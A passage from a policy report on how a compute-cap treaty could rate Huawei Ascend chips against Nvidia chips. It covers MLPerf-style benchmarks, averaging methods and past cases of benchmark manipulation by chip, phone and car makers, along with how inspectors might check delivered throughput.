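Getting both models to work took twelve patches to the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running AI models. Some of the faults these patches fixed caused crashes, and one silently corrupted the model's output. For the image model, Yu switched off two features that speed up work across several chips, because they failed with image inputs. The safest setup for the text model also left off the feature that guesses tokens ahead. Chips still crashed under sustained load, so a monitoring program checked the service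 every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

The text model's total throughput peaked at about four concurrent streams. At six, dozens of requests were waiting, more requests timed out, and each stream's throughput had fallen to roughly a fifth. Each stream must have carried many requests for dozens to be waiting, so the result is not directly comparable with Huawei's 96 requests per chip.

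Yu attributes the low peak to Huawei's software stack, but the study can't establish that because it covers one server and one series of vLLM versions, with no comparison run on Nvidia chips. The models also use some of the least-tested features, and Yu presents the speed measurements as rough observations. The study is good evidence that a small team could struggle with Ascend in mid-2026, but it provides no utilization ratio. DeepSeek has since released its own Ascend kernels and serving code. Under a cap, an owner who wanted a low rating could still present a deployment like this one without falsifying anything.

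### Training ratio, inference ratio or the higher of the two

An agreement can't simply rate each chip by its declared use, because the owner can switch a 950DT from serving users to training a model the same day just by loading a different program.

Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference. In this kind of training, the model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favor the better ones. Cunningham points out that most of the time goes into producing the answers, which is inference. If an H100 spent 80% of its time on decode and 20% on parameter updates, the formula for mixed work would give a 950DT a ratio of 0.94, compared with 0.51 for training limited entirely by arithmetic.

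The true ratio for reinforcement learning may be lower than 0.94 because no user is waiting for the answers, so the developer can use very large batches, which make decode speed depend more on arithmetic. Long chains of reasoning have the opposite effect, since their large KV caches make decode depend more on memory bandwidth. Either way, a ratio from a pre-training run would probably understate what Ascend chips can contribute to training a modern model.

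The table shows what a country could have under different ratios if it filled a cap of one million H100-equivalents with 950DTs. The figures are based on chip specifications and assume equal utilization.

| Ratio in the agreement | 950DTs allowed | Arithmetic, in H100s | Bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (arithmetic) | 1,960,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,330,000 |
| 0.71 (half prefill, half decode) | 1,410,000 | 720,000 | 1,680,000 |
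| 1.19 (bandwidth) | 840,000 | 430,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the arithmetic ratio, the country could run far more decode than one million H100s could. That may be acceptable if the agreement is meant only to limit pre-training, but not if it also covers reinforcement learning or the number of AI agents a country can run. The higher ratio guarantees that neither kind of work exceeds the cap, but it leaves the country with 43% of the permitted arithmetic. The same rule would have to apply to Nvidia's chips. It would hardly change the B300's count, since its ratios are 2.27 by 16-bit arithmetic and 2.39 by bandwidth, but an H20 would count as 1.19 H100s instead of 0.15.

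Capping a country's total peak arithmetic and total memory bandwidth separately would be better than using the higher ratio. The January 2026 American export rule similarly sets separate limits on both for a single chip. A country with only 950DTs could still have 840,000 of them. But a country with a mixture of chips could use its whole allowance of both, whereas using the higher ratio means counting every chip as if it were always doing what it does best. The parties would also avoid having to agree on how much arithmetic a unit of bandwidth is worth.

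A rule based on delivered throughput could work the same way, with a training run and a decode test as separate reference workloads. The parties would have to agree on the model, text length, latency limit, cache rule and system size for the decode test. A country could understate its throughput on either workload.

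## Standard benchmarks: could MLPerf-style tests set an exchange rate?

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a set of speed tests for AI hardware called MLPerf. Every entrant trains or runs the same models on the same data, which removes many of the differences that make reports from training runs hard to compare. Negotiators of an agreement on computing power could use much of this method, but they could not take a ratio between Ascend and Nvidia chips from the existing results, because published accounts of the 2026 rounds mention no Ascend chip. They would also have to change the rules, because MLPerf's entrants volunteer and want high scores, while the parties to a cap would want low scores for their own chips and high ones for their rival's.

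### Time to a quality target

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. An image classifier, for example, had to label 75.9% of its test images correctly. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* that the organizers did not choose throughput as the measure because some changes that raise it also make a model learn less from each example. The image classifier ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through its data when the system processed images in batches of about 4,000, and more than 80 with batches of about 16,000. Dell Technologies, a regular entrant, says throughput is easy to inflate with larger batches.

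The clock starts when the system first touches the data and stops when the model reaches the target. The measured time excludes starting up the machine and up to 20 minutes of preparing the model. Because training involves chance, entrants in the original tests had to repeat image tasks five times and other tasks ten times. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining error at very roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for the others. If two results were each off by 5% in opposite directions, the ratio between them would be off by about 10%.

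The closed division is meant for comparing hardware. Entrants may rewrite the program for their own chips, but it must stay mathematically equivalent to a reference version. According to Kanter, one of MLPerf's organizers, they can change the batch size and the number format but not the number of layers or the order of the data. For one language model test, AMD lists three adjustable settings: batch size, learning rate and the length of the warm-up at the start of training. Reference convergence points limit how these settings can affect learning. If a model reaches the target with less data than the reference program needs at the same settings, MLCommons increases the time to match the expected amount of data.

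The open division also allows changes to the model and the training method. The server maker HPE describes one such entry in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of entrants' statements. On a single rack of Nvidia GB300s, HPE cut the training time of Llama 3.1 405B from 475 minutes to 50 by shortening the warm-up and using smaller batches. The hardware was the same, so an exchange rate would need the closed division's limits on such changes. But settings that suit thousands of chips can make a small system look almost ten times slower than it needs to be.

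MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs finished models. A standard program sends the requests and records the answers, and some tests require 99% or 99.9% of a target accuracy. In the offline scenario, the system can process all requests in whatever order is fastest. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and users can wait only so long. The interactive scenario has a stricter limit. NVIDIA lists these results from the April 2026 round, in tokens per second:

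| Scenario | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 2,494,310 | 1,046,150 |
| Server | 1,555,110 | 1,096,770 |
| Interactive | 250,634 | 677,199 |

Throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in the interactive scenario is a tenth of what it is offline, while on GPT-OSS-120B it is only 35% lower. The figures come from several entries, so differences in system size may explain part of the gap. A treaty would have to specify the scenario as well as the model.

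### Review by competitors

MLPerf relies on competitors to check each other's work. Its rules require each entrant to hand over its code and logs and to review at least one other entry. Reviewers have a week to file objections, and audit results are due by the same deadline. Entrants in the inference tests must also run automated tests of compliance with some of the rules. If discussion does not settle an objection, the entrants vote on it. Each organization has one vote and may vote on its own entries. The rules describe this as a balance of interests, since an entrant's competitors also sit on the committee.

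A treaty with only two parties would not have that balance, because every dispute would end in a tie. MLPerf breaks ties with the vote of a chair who has not entered the round or, if no such chair can vote, with a random number generator. A treaty would need arbitrators both sides accept.

MLPerf also sorts results by availability. To qualify as available, a system must be on sale or for rent, have at least one outside customer, and run software that is well supported for general use. Entrants can submit a system as a preview, but it must be at least as fast when they resubmit it as available. Unreleased systems go into a separate category for research and internal use. These categories protect buyers from results they could not reproduce. A cap based on the available category would miss faster private software that a state could still use.

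Other operators can reproduce the results fairly well when they use the same software. AMD reports that its partners' results on two language model tests came within 6% of its own.

### From training times to a ratio

The number of chips multiplied by the training time gives the chip-minutes a task requires. Dividing one chip's total by the other's gives the equivalence ratio:

Ascend-to-Nvidia ratio = (Nvidia chips × Nvidia minutes) / (Ascend chips × Ascend minutes)

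The latest training round, published on November 16, 2026, allows this calculation for two generations of Nvidia chips. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Vera Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes and that 1,024 chips in GB300 systems took 8.03 minutes. One Vera Rubin chip therefore counts as 1.94 GB300 chips on this test. On the other six tests the ratio is between 1.4 and 1.6, and it is lowest for a recommendation model and for reinforcement learning with Qwen3.5.

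System size can change the result even more than the task. The table gives times from the June 2026 round. The first is from the cloud company Lambda, the third from NVIDIA, and the others from the cloud company CoreWeave.

| Test | System | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 B200 | 96.46 | 772 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64 B200 | 26.98 | 1,727 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 512 GB300 | 7.43 | 3,804 |
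| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 GB300 | 5.54 | 11,346 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 GB300 | 3.09 | 12,657 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 16,548 |

Comparing the second and third rows would rate a GB300 chip at 0.45 of a B200, although the GB300 is newer and faster. In CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 results, which the company calls near-linear scaling, each chip in the largest system did only 69% as much useful work as each chip in the smallest. Larger systems spend more time communicating, and they usually process larger batches, from which the model learns less per example.

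Even a rule that sets the system size can favor one side. Suppose an Ascend chip were half as fast as a GB300 chip at every system size in the DeepSeek-V3 test. With equal numbers of chips, its ratio would be 0.50. If the treaty required both systems to finish in the same time, matching 2,048 GB300 chips would take about 4,900 Ascends. The ratio would fall to 0.42 because the larger Ascend system would lose more to communication.

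Power limits also affect the ratio. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, ran the same fine-tuning test on two versions of Nvidia's Hopper design, the GH200 and the H200. With equal numbers of chips, the GH200 took 30–35% longer. It drew about 510 watts, compared with 700 for the H200, and KRAI believes this largely explains the difference. A treaty would therefore have to specify the power setting for each test.

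Both results should also come from the same round, because new software raised Nvidia's inference results by up to 1.6 times between April and September, as HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports.

### Combining several tests

MLPerf publishes no overall score because, according to Mattson and colleagues, no set of weights suits every user and entrants can skip tests. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that only Nvidia entered all seven tests in the November training round. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let users combine results themselves if they explain the method and do not present the score as official.

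A cap needs a way to combine results, and there are three common averages. For ratios r₁ to rₙ from n tests, they are:

arithmetic mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

For Vera Rubin and GB300, the seven ratios give 1.57, 1.56 and 1.55. The method hardly matters there because the tests roughly agree. It matters much more for the Ascend 950DT, whose specifications imply a ratio to the H100 of 0.51 for prefill and 1.19 for decode:

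| Average | 950DT-to-H100 ratio | 950DTs under a cap of one million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.85 | 1.18 million |
| Geometric | 0.78 | 1.28 million |
| Harmonic | 0.71 | 1.40 million |

The arithmetic mean is correct for work that would keep an Ascend busy for equal times on prefill and decode, and the harmonic mean is correct for work that would do the same on an H100. The choice of mean therefore determines which chip's running times set the weights for prefill and decode. If negotiators expressed the H100 in units of the 950DT and took the arithmetic mean, they would get 1.40, which is the same as rating the 950DT at 0.71 of an H100. Two parties could both ask for "the average" and get ratings almost 20% apart.

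The geometric mean is an attractive compromise because it gives the same answer whichever chip is the unit, but it does not correspond to any fixed mix of work. A better method is to agree on how much of each kind of work a typical data center does, then add up the time each chip needs for that mix.

AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, uses a different method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) sets out the scoring, and *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports the results. For a range of multiples of the fastest entry's time, the organizers calculate the share of tasks that an entry finishes within that limit. They combine these shares into a score, which is 1.0 for an entry that is fastest on every task. This works for ranking a field of competitors, but it would be a poor exchange rate because adding a third chip could change the scores of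 the first two.

AlgoPerf assigns an infinite training time to an entry that misses the target. If a treaty did the same, the chip's ratio on that test would be zero, and so would the geometric or harmonic mean of its ratios across all tests. An owner could then make its chips count as zero by failing a single test. Using the ratio of peak specifications for any failed test would remove that incentive.

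### Ascend and other Chinese chips

Huawei took part in MLPerf around 2020, but TechInsights reports that it posted training results only for ResNet-50, using a cluster of 512 Ascend 910s. The cluster was 32% faster than a similar one. Outside MLPerf, Huawei reported that one chip trained ResNet-50 at 1,787 images per second, 9% faster than Nvidia's 2017 V100. The Ascend's 16-bit peak was about twice the V100's (256 against 125 TFLOPS), so a ratio based on this test would have been about half the ratio based on peak specifications.

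These results can't help set a ratio now because ResNet-50 measures image classification, the chip is two generations older than the 910C, and MLCommons last used the test in version 4.1 of the suite.

Other Chinese companies have entered chips in the inference tests. Alibaba submitted its Hanguang 800 in 2019, and the startups Biren and Moffett AI submitted theirs in 2022. Chinese companies have also made entries that did not focus on Chinese chips. For example, huangzhiyuan (2020) lists Alibaba, Inspur and an organization from Shenzhen among the entrants in that year's training round.

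The June 2026 training round included no Ascend chips. Huawei was not among the 24 entrants, which used accelerators from Nvidia and AMD (MLCommons, 2026). Accounts of the April and September inference rounds mention only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

A company's absence from an MLPerf test is weak evidence about its chips. taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google kept its newest chip out of the April round and that AMD skipped the DeepSeek-R1 test. Five months later, AMD had the fastest result on that test, using 512 chips. Nvidia's largest systems in the same round had 288, so AMD's lead does not show that its chip was faster. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the April results only partly comparable because each company chose the tasks and system sizes that suited it.

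Anyone with Ascend chips can adapt and run the public reference programs without waiting for Huawei to enter MLPerf. But only members and test partners of MLCommons can submit results for review, and everyone else must label their results unverified.

China also has its own benchmarks. AIPerf, which researchers at Peng Cheng Laboratory and Tsinghua University introduced in 2020, makes a computer search automatically for good neural networks and counts the operations it completes per second. The task grows with the computer, so the test works on very large clusters. Its score directly measures delivered throughput, but finding networks for image recognition is not much like training a language model.

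*AIBench Training* (2020), a Chinese-led suite, is closer to MLPerf and times how long a system takes to reach a target quality on nineteen tasks. Its developers estimated that running every task five times would take 45.5 days on their hardware, and that MLPerf's seven tasks at the time would take more than 74 days. A joint suite could include tests from both countries, but running nineteen tests on every version of every chip would be expensive.

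### Correcting results that are too slow

MLPerf's safeguards catch results that overstate performance but not results that understate it, which makes sense when entrants want to win. MLCommons adjusts a result when a model needs less data than the reference program, but not when it needs more. After publication, members can challenge a result only if fixing the fault would lower the performance by more than 5%.

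A treaty would also need the opposite rules, to stop owners from understating their chips' performance. If a chip's owner chose settings that made the model learn slowly, the inspectors could reduce the measured training time to what the expected amount of data would have taken. The other party could also challenge a score by running a valid program at least 5% faster on the same chip, and the faster result would replace the owner's. MLPerf's training tests have a milder rule that lets entrants borrow a competitor's settings during the review and resubmit. Under a treaty, the reviewer could impose better settings on the chip's owner. An unchallenged low score would still be weak evidence that the chip is slow, because the other party might have failed to find a faster program.

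### Who writes the code

In MLPerf, the companies that want a high score do most of the tuning. If a treaty left each party to tune its own chips, neither would have a reason to tune them well.

The parties could avoid tuning by running each maker's public software unmodified. Mattson (2020) listed an "out-of-the box division" among MLPerf's possible future additions. An exchange rate based on untuned software would favor China, because Ascend's software usually has more room to improve than Nvidia's. The Shenzhen engineers started from a public recipe that delivered only about a third of the throughput they later reached.

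Another option is to let both parties write programs for both chips and count the fastest valid program for each. American engineers would then try to speed up Ascend, and Chinese engineers would do the same for Nvidia's chips. A party could lower its own chip's score by holding back its best code only if the other party failed to match that code.

The two sides would not be equally good at getting throughput out of each other's chips. Chinese engineers have years of experience with CUDA, while few Americans have used CANN. If American engineers reached only 80% of the throughput that Huawei's could, and Chinese engineers got full throughput from Nvidia's chips, the Ascend's rating would be 20% too low. China could then hold 25% more Ascends than it should. AI agents that write kernels should narrow this gap, as should Huawei's publication of CANN's source code.

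Each side would also need the other's chips. The United States considers exports to China case by case for chips below a certain TPP, and the B300 is well above that limit. The parties could place both kinds of chip in a third country and let engineers use them remotely, but both sides may be unwilling to run their best kernels where the other can copy them.

A neutral team could write all the code instead. Some MLPerf entrants test hardware they did not make, such as KRAI and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean nonprofit that tested a single Nvidia server in June 2026. A treaty would need a much larger team with experts in both chips. Just running the tests can take a lot of computing time. AlgoPerf's organizers used about 49,240 hours on servers with eight V100s each to score one competition, or more than five years on one server.

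The most promising of these arrangements is to score each chip with the best program from either side and have a neutral team check that the programs are valid. Each party wants the other's chips to score high, so it has a reason to write good programs for them, and the method does not depend on either party being honest about its own chips.

### Workloads, tuning time and other settings

Vendors help choose MLPerf's models. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* thanks a task force with chairs from NVIDIA and KRAI for creating the text-to-video test, and a task force with a chair from Dell for creating another test. MLPerf's rules normally require a separate advisory board to approve new tests, and the organizers try to include people who do not submit results. For a treaty, the board would matter more than the task forces. American negotiators would probably propose established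 dense models, on which Ascend has reached about the same utilization as Nvidia, while Chinese negotiators would propose newer MoE models, on which Ascend has often done worse.

If each party chose half the tests, both could choose extreme cases. It would be fairer for a neutral board to choose tests based on models that are widely used in both countries. Two of the seven tests in the November round already use Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5, so an American-led suite need not use only American models.

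Tuning time should be long enough for both sides to make the large early gains on a new model. MLPerf freezes a new model about 20 weeks before entries are due. The Shenzhen team needed at most three months for its 2.93-fold gain, so 20 weeks seems about right. A shorter period would lower the Ascend's rating and so favor China.

Number formats would be more contentious. MLPerf lets entrants choose a format as long as the model reaches its target, and Nvidia and AMD both used 4-bit arithmetic in June 2026. Free choice would lower the rating of the Ascend 910C, which has no FP8 mode. Free choice is still the better rule if the purpose is to measure what each chip can do in practice, because no owner would give up the faster format.

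Test length also matters. CoreWeave's run on 8,192 chips lasted two minutes. Beam's three-week run on 6,144 chips stopped about once every five hours. A two-minute test would almost always miss such stops. A test lasting several days would include failures, and would lower the rating of Ascend clusters if they fail more often.

The table shows which way each choice would probably move the ratio, given late-2026 software. A lower rating for Ascend favors China, because China can then have more Ascend chips under its cap.

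| Choice | Favors China | Favors the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New MoE model | Established dense model |
| Code | Public software without tuning | Best program from either side |
| Tuning time | A few weeks | Several months |
| Number format | Any that reaches the quality target | 16-bit only |
| System size | Both systems finish in the same time | Both systems have the same number of chips |
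| Length of test | Several days | A few minutes |
| Average over prefill and decode (950DT) | Harmonic | Arithmetic |

The parties could trade concessions on these choices, but they would do better to settle them before anyone runs a test. Once the results are known, each side can calculate how much each rule would help or hurt it.

### Replacing old workloads

None of the seven models in MLPerf's first training round in 2018 is still in the suite. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes a typical change, in which the language model Llama 3.1 8B replaced BERT and the image generator Flux.1 replaced Stable Diffusion v2. MLPerf begins planning a round about 28 weeks ahead and adds at most two tests at a time.

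Under a treaty, each replacement of a test would change the number of chips the parties could have. Suppose the Ascend's ratio is 0.80 on each of four tests that take an H100 equal time. If a test using a new model replaced one of them, and the Ascend's ratio on it was 0.50, the overall ratio would fall to 0.70, and China could add 15% more Ascends without any change to the hardware. If a later model suited the Ascend better, China would have to switch some chips off.

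Each party would therefore try to block replacements that hurt it. A fixed timetable would help. For example, the oldest test could be retired every two years, with the neutral board choosing its successor. The new test could start with a small weight and reach its full weight over the following two years. The ratio would then change gradually, and engineers on both sides would have time to tune their software before the new test counted in full.

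## The record of benchmark manipulation

Between 2003 and 2026, makers of processors, graphics chips and phones inflated their benchmark scores because high scores sell products. But the owner of a chip subject to a cap would want a low score. Car makers similarly want low readings when a regulator tests their emissions, and Volkswagen's diesel software is the closest precedent for a product that performed better in a regulator's test than in use.

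A manufacturer can raise a benchmark score by tuning its software to speed up real programs as well as the test, by tuning it to speed up only the test, or by making the product recognize the test and behave differently during it. Benchmark organizers accept tuning that helps real programs and forbid the rest, but it is sometimes hard to tell whether a particular change qualifies.

### Intel's compiler and the SPEC tests

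The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes processor tests that buyers use mainly to compare servers and workstations. It distributes the tests as source code, so a score depends partly on the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions.

In February 2024 SPEC attached a note to many published results from its 2017 suite. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reproduces the note. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one test, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. ServeTheHome first counted over 2,000 affected results, while Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* puts the number above 2,600 and lists compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0.

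Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate from the news site Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%. That score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so if only xalancbmk gained, it would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ = 2.37).

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares published results for two generations of Intel processors with nearly identical cores. The newer one has a higher clock speed and was faster on nine of the ten tests, but much slower on xalancbmk, because the compiler used to test it no longer had the optimization.

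The sanction was mild. SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimization but left the old ones in its database, although the Tom's Hardware headline calls them invalidated. Intel had removed the optimization before the notes appeared. Server makers such as Dell and HPE had produced flagged results with Intel's compiler and may not have known about the optimization. A data center operator could likewise run manipulated software for an inspector without knowing it.

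### Where SPEC draws the line

A large gain on one test does not prove cheating. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compares two versions of LLVM, a widely used general compiler, on SPEC's 2026 suite. Moving from version 20 to version 22 made a test that queries encrypted data 63% faster on an Intel system, 90% faster on an AMD one and 129% faster on an Nvidia one. The Nvidia gain is about as large as the one SPEC ruled against. ServeTheHome treats it as ordinary compiler progress, although it could not identify the change responsible. The new version also raised the Nvidia system's speed relative to the Intel system's on this test by a factor of 1.4.

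In its rules for the 2017 suite, SPEC (2020) required that an optimization improve performance for a larger class of programs than the suite itself, but conceded that an exact line is sometimes hard to draw.

SPEC's rules for the 2026 suite are more specific. They ban "benchmark specials", which are optimizations tuned too narrowly to a SPEC test to be reasonably useful in independently written, real programs. An optimization is a special if the test's name or file path triggers it, if the compiler contains parts of the test's code, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the test. It is not a special if it speeds up independent real-world code by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with and without it. If an optimization meets both criteria or neither, SPEC considers other evidence, such as whether a community compiler project has adopted it.

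SPEC has no independent auditor, and its rules rely on testers being honest. However, any SPEC member can request the raw files behind a public claim, and SPEC (2026) lists AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA among the members of the committee for these tests. The files must reach all interested members within ten working days. Like MLPerf's peer review, this works because rivals gain by exposing an inflated score. Under a cap, a rival would gain by exposing an understated score, but raw files would help less because they would accurately record a slow run.

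### Graphics drivers and phones that recognized the test

The developer version of the graphics test 3DMark03 let users move the camera. In 2003, members of a testing program run by the test's publisher, Futuremark, moved the camera off its usual path and saw that Nvidia hardware drew some scenes strangely. In one, the sky ended abruptly just outside the standard view.

Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) traced the faults to Nvidia's driver, the software that passes a program's instructions to the graphics chip. The driver contained eight mechanisms for detecting parts of the test. When it detected a scene, it skipped some of the work, such as clearing old image data, or replaced a calculation with one that took less computation and produced a similar picture.

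Futuremark then made trivial changes to the test's code, such as swapping two registers, without changing the work the chip had to do. The drivers no longer recognized the test, and the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark calls this a 24.1% drop, but that is how much the drivers had inflated the clean score. A chip from Nvidia's competitor ATI lost 1.9%, mostly because its driver also recognized one scene.

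Futuremark's patched test worked only for a time. Weinand found in *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23* that a later Nvidia driver raised the same model's score on it from 4,729 to 5,715. Futuremark imposed no lasting penalty on Nvidia. Chip makers help fund 3DMark by joining Futuremark's development program, and Futuremark (2003) announced in August that Nvidia had rejoined. An inspectorate that depended on the parties for money could face similar pressure to settle a dispute quickly.

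Huawei's phones are a more recent example. Frumusanu (2018), in *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks*, explains that the company's 2018 models limited power to about 4 to 4.5 watts when running 3D programs, but exempted a list of benchmarks. UL, which owned the 3DMark benchmark, compared the public app with a private version that ran the same tests. UL (2018) reports that the public app's scores were up to 47% higher. UL removed four models from its rankings, three after its own tests and the P20 based on evidence from the news site AnandTech.

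A Huawei executive defended the practice by saying that competitors got high scores and "Huawei cannot stay silent", as quoted by Gizmodo Australia. The next day, UL and Huawei announced that UL would restore the scores once all users could switch on the faster mode themselves. UL's rules allow such modes if they are off by default, but otherwise require a phone to run the benchmark as it would any other app.

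The same check still worked eight years later. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) describes how UL tested the phones with a renamed copy of the app after a YouTuber noticed unusual scores. Scores from the public version were up to 24% higher than those from the renamed copy, and UL delisted two models.

The disputes over AI chips described earlier, such as those over the timing of AMD's MI300X and Huawei's comparison with the H20, concern the choice of test conditions, not software that detects when a test is running. A seller can gain a lot by choosing favorable conditions without breaking any benchmark's rules.

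### When a low score is better

The maker of the REDMAGIC phones told Android Authority that their scores reflected what the hardware could achieve with all its cooling and performance features on. This is a poor excuse to a buyer, because the phones' surfaces reached more than 50°C in places and UL could not find a way to run the test in the ordinary mode. But a party to a cap would want to know what a chip can do at its fastest sustainable setting, so the score that misled phone buyers would be closer to the number that party needs. Nvidia's inflated 3DMark03 scores would not help in the same way, because its drivers did less work than the test required.

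A chip's owner could reverse Huawei's approach by applying a power limit during an inspection and lifting it afterwards, much like the firmware threshold in China Telecom's training run. Suppose this hid as much performance as the gap between the two 3DMark apps' scores on Huawei's phones. A 910C that delivers 0.59 times the throughput of an H100 would appear to deliver 0.40 times. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, China could have about 2.5 million of these chips instead of 1.7 million.

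Inflated scores could still occur under a cap, but they would come from the other party. If each side could write test programs for the other's chips, American engineers would gain from a program that made Ascend chips fast only on the agreed test, and Chinese engineers would gain from doing the same with Nvidia's chips.

The damage from manipulating one test would depend on how many tests the treaty used. If the rating were a geometric mean, a 2.4-fold gain on one of ten tests would raise it by 9%, as in the Intel case, while the same gain on one of four would raise it by 24%. SPEC's rule that an optimization must also help independent code would therefore be worth copying to check programs written by a rival.

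### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, but concluded that they could not do so with a car that enough people would buy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognized the published driving cycles of the official laboratory test. The car met the limits during the test, but on the road the software reduced the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016 (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

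Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia University team that exposed the software, recalls that the International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) were not looking for fraud when they put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The project award was only about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

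Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the team delivered its report. Until then, its employees gave regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. Volkswagen also made the software better at detecting a test by having it monitor the angle of the steering wheel. It distributed this change in an update that it falsely described as a fix for durability and emissions problems.

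The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. It also had to road-test its cars with the kind of equipment that had exposed it.

A party whose Ascend or Nvidia chips are under a cap could deceive inspectors in much the same way, by using software it controls to make the chips compute more slowly during a test than in normal use. A published reference workload would be as easy for the software to recognize as a published driving cycle. The party would also have innocent explanations for the slow result, since new models often do run slowly on Ascend chips until engineers have tuned the kernels.

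But slowing a chip down is much easier than what Volkswagen did. Its cars had to detect a test on their own, which required code that investigators could find. A data center operator knows when inspectors are coming and can load an older kernel library. Inspectors who later found that library would still have to prove that the operator had chosen it to deceive them.

A later measurement of a chip would also be less conclusive than the road tests of Volkswagen's cars. A chip that runs twice as fast a year after its test may just have better software, while a car that emits 20 times the limit on the road breaks the rules whatever the reason. Anyone with a portable instrument could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust without the company's help, but to measure the throughput of a working cluster, inspectors would have to enter the owner's data center and see what its chips were computing.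 The United States could also prosecute Volkswagen and indict its managers, which neither party to a treaty could realistically do to the other.

### How the manipulation came to light

The table gives the size of each effect, the method that exposed it and the approximate time this took.

| Case | Size of the effect | What exposed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia drivers, 2003 | Score 24% too high | Movable camera and altered code | 9 days for the main driver, longer for earlier ones |
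| Huawei phones, 2018 | Up to 47% | Outside testers, then a private copy of the test | At most about 8 months |
| Intel compiler, 2024 | 9% overall | A SPEC ruling; method not given in the note | Up to about 2 years |
| REDMAGIC phones, 2026 | Up to 24% | A YouTuber, then a renamed copy of the test | About a month from the YouTuber's report to delisting |
| Volkswagen, 2015 | Emissions up to 40 times the limit | Measurements on the road | Over 6 years to the admission |

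The nine days run from May 14, when NVIDIA's *Win9x* (2003) dates the release of driver 44.03, to Futuremark's audit on May 23.

Independent replication of the published test would not have caught products that detected the test and changed their behavior. Anyone who ran the public 3DMark app on an affected phone would have got the same inflated score, and a second laboratory repeating the emissions test would have passed the same Volkswagens. A treaty would still need replication, which is good at catching false reports and honest mistakes, but two laboratories may get the same result because both tested a chip in its slow mode.

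Changing the test exposed the manipulation in graphics drivers and phones because their software could no longer detect the test. The same method would catch an Ascend chip programmed to slow down when it detected the reference workload, but not an owner who slowed every program while inspectors were present. To catch that owner, inspectors would need data on how the chips run when no test has been announced, equivalent to the road measurements.

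Inspectors would also have to change a test without making it harder. Futuremark swapped registers and UL renamed an app, and neither change should affect a product that gives the benchmark no special treatment. Renaming the kernels in an AI workload or feeding it different text should also be harmless. Changing its matrix sizes would not be harmless, because Huawei's library can be several times slower on a shape it hasn't been tuned for. The chips' owner could then blame a poor result on the sizes the inspectors chose.

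These cases were all detected, so they do not show how common manipulation is or what share of it is caught. The table probably also understates how long detection takes, because it leaves out any scheme that is still unnoticed after ten years. Phones and graphics cards also have thousands of independent testers, who can buy the product in a shop and have an audience for any cheating they find. A data center full of Ascend chips would have only a few inspectors, whose access would be limited by the treaty.

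## Incentives and verification: can delivered throughput be checked?

When inspectors watch a chip complete a workload, they learn that it can work at least that fast. They don't learn how much faster it could run with better software. Peak performance sets a limit from above, so the chip's real capability on that workload lies between two known values:

witnessed throughput ≤ best achievable throughput ≤ peak performance

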